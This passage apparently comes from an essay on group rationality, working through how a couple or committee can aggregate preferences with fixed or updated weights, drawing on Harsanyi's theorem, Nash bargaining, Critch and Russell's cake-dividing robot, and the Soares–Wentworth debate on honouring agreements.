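Living in Atlanta instead of Boston gives Alice 0.3 more and Bob 0.4 less. A weighted sum favours Atlanta only if Alice's weight is more than 4/3 times Bob's. The ratio of her weight to his is below 4/3 without California and above it with an 80% chance of California. With any fixed ratio other than 4/3, the couple would have to prefer the same city in both trees.

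We need a further assumption to get one set of weights for all trees. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe the version of this result that Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each individual and a social planner satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner respects unanimous preferences between lotteries. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted average of the individuals' utility functions. One of the axioms is independence, which the couple rejects. The geometry gives fixed weights across trees only if we assume independence first, so we cannot use it to argue that the couple should accept independence.

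The weights also depend on what each partner would get without an agreement. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explanation of Garrabrant's approach, derives the product rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies the parties' gains over what each could get alone. The couple's figures assume that each would get 0. If Alice could get 0.35 on her own, her gain would be 0.35 in Atlanta and 0.05 in Boston. The products would be 0.035 and 0.025, so the couple would rank Atlanta above Boston even with no prospect of California.

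### When one set of weights is enough

If Alice and Bob know the whole tree and choose one plan for it, they can write down its weights and use them for every later decision. If the offer fails, for example, weights of 2.2 and 1.2 give Atlanta a score of 1.66 and Boston 1.48, so they move to Atlanta. They don't need to consider California again, because Bob's good prospects have already lowered his weight.

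This works because a weighted sum of expected utilities is also an expected utility. Its average over a chance node is highest when it is as high as possible on every branch, so a couple that keeps the same weights will later continue the plan it chose at the start. Within this tree, the couple behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser and satisfies separability.

Ties are an exception. When the product committee tosses a coin between A and B, the members' expected utilities are 0.5 and 1, so their weights are 2 and 1. With these weights, A, B and the coin toss all score 2. The committee may therefore toss the coin, but it doesn't have to do so or respect the result unless it also records its plan.

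A couple choosing where to live for life may face something close to one fixed tree, but a standing committee usually does not, because new proposals keep arriving. Suppose Alice and Bob adopted weights of 2.5 and 2 while considering only the two cities, and then Bob heard about California. If they kept the weights, they would choose Boston as their fallback, even though their product rule would now favour Atlanta. If they set new weights, they would follow the product rule but lose the consistency that fixed weights provide.

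A committee can reduce this problem by treating its whole future as one large tree, with chance nodes for the kinds of proposal it expects. The more kinds of proposal the tree includes, the more decisions a single set of weights covers. But the weights then depend on the committee's forecast, and a different forecast might require different weights. Hammond's unrestricted domain covers far more than one large tree and its subtrees.

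### Members with different beliefs

Fixed weights can also fail within a single tree if the members disagree about probabilities. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing its colour. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

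If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights would not carry out this bet, because once it has seen the cake, the colour makes no difference to anyone's utility. With equal weights, it would split the cake whatever the colour. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight exceeded 2/3, and then she would get a green cake too. To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot observed. If the weights start equal and the robot sees a red cake, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the whole cake.

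The geometric result still holds, because the bet maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities at the start, each calculated from that member's own beliefs. The weights change only after an observation. When the members have the same beliefs, an observation multiplies everyone's weight by the same number, so the ratio stays fixed. Wentworth and Lorell's contract also needs shared beliefs, since John and David must agree on how often each swap will come up. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the argument work when beliefs differ.

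### Members who lose later

If the committee has agreed to accept both offers and (3, −1) arrives, the second member has to accept a loss of 1 that nothing later will make up for. If the first member could transfer 2 units of utility to the second, both would end up with 1. With such transfers, the committee would unanimously accept either offer when it arrived, without a prior agreement. A prior agreement matters when the gains are hard to share, as they are for Alice and Bob.

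The agreement also has to bind both members. If only the second member kept a veto, the committee would accept (−1, 3) and refuse (3, −1), leaving the first member with an expected utility of −0.5. The first member would do better with no agreement, so would not sign unless the second gave up the veto too.

Repetition can replace a binding contract. Suppose that each offer is followed, with probability d, by another pair of equally likely offers, and that a single refusal ends the cooperation permanently. Future rounds are then worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), to each member. This is at least as large as a loss of 1 when d is at least 1/2, so a committee that is likely to meet again can keep the agreement out of self-interest. Bob has no such incentive to accept Atlanta, because the couple will choose a home only once.

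Soares expects sufficiently capable agents to honour such agreements even without repeated offers, because agents who do so end up richer on average. Wentworth replied that little follows from this about many existing systems. Traders in financial markets coordinate poorly, and the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making agreements with each other over the body's energy supply.

An agreement on weights is harder to enforce than an agreement on particular offers. Anyone can check whether the committee accepted (3, −1). But to apply equal weights, the committee has to know how much the second member stands to lose, and that member has a reason to exaggerate. If the second member reported a loss of 4 instead of 1, the total would fall from 2 to −1, and the committee would refuse the offer. The members therefore need to fix their utilities along with their weights before they know who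 will lose, which is difficult for proposals nobody has imagined yet.
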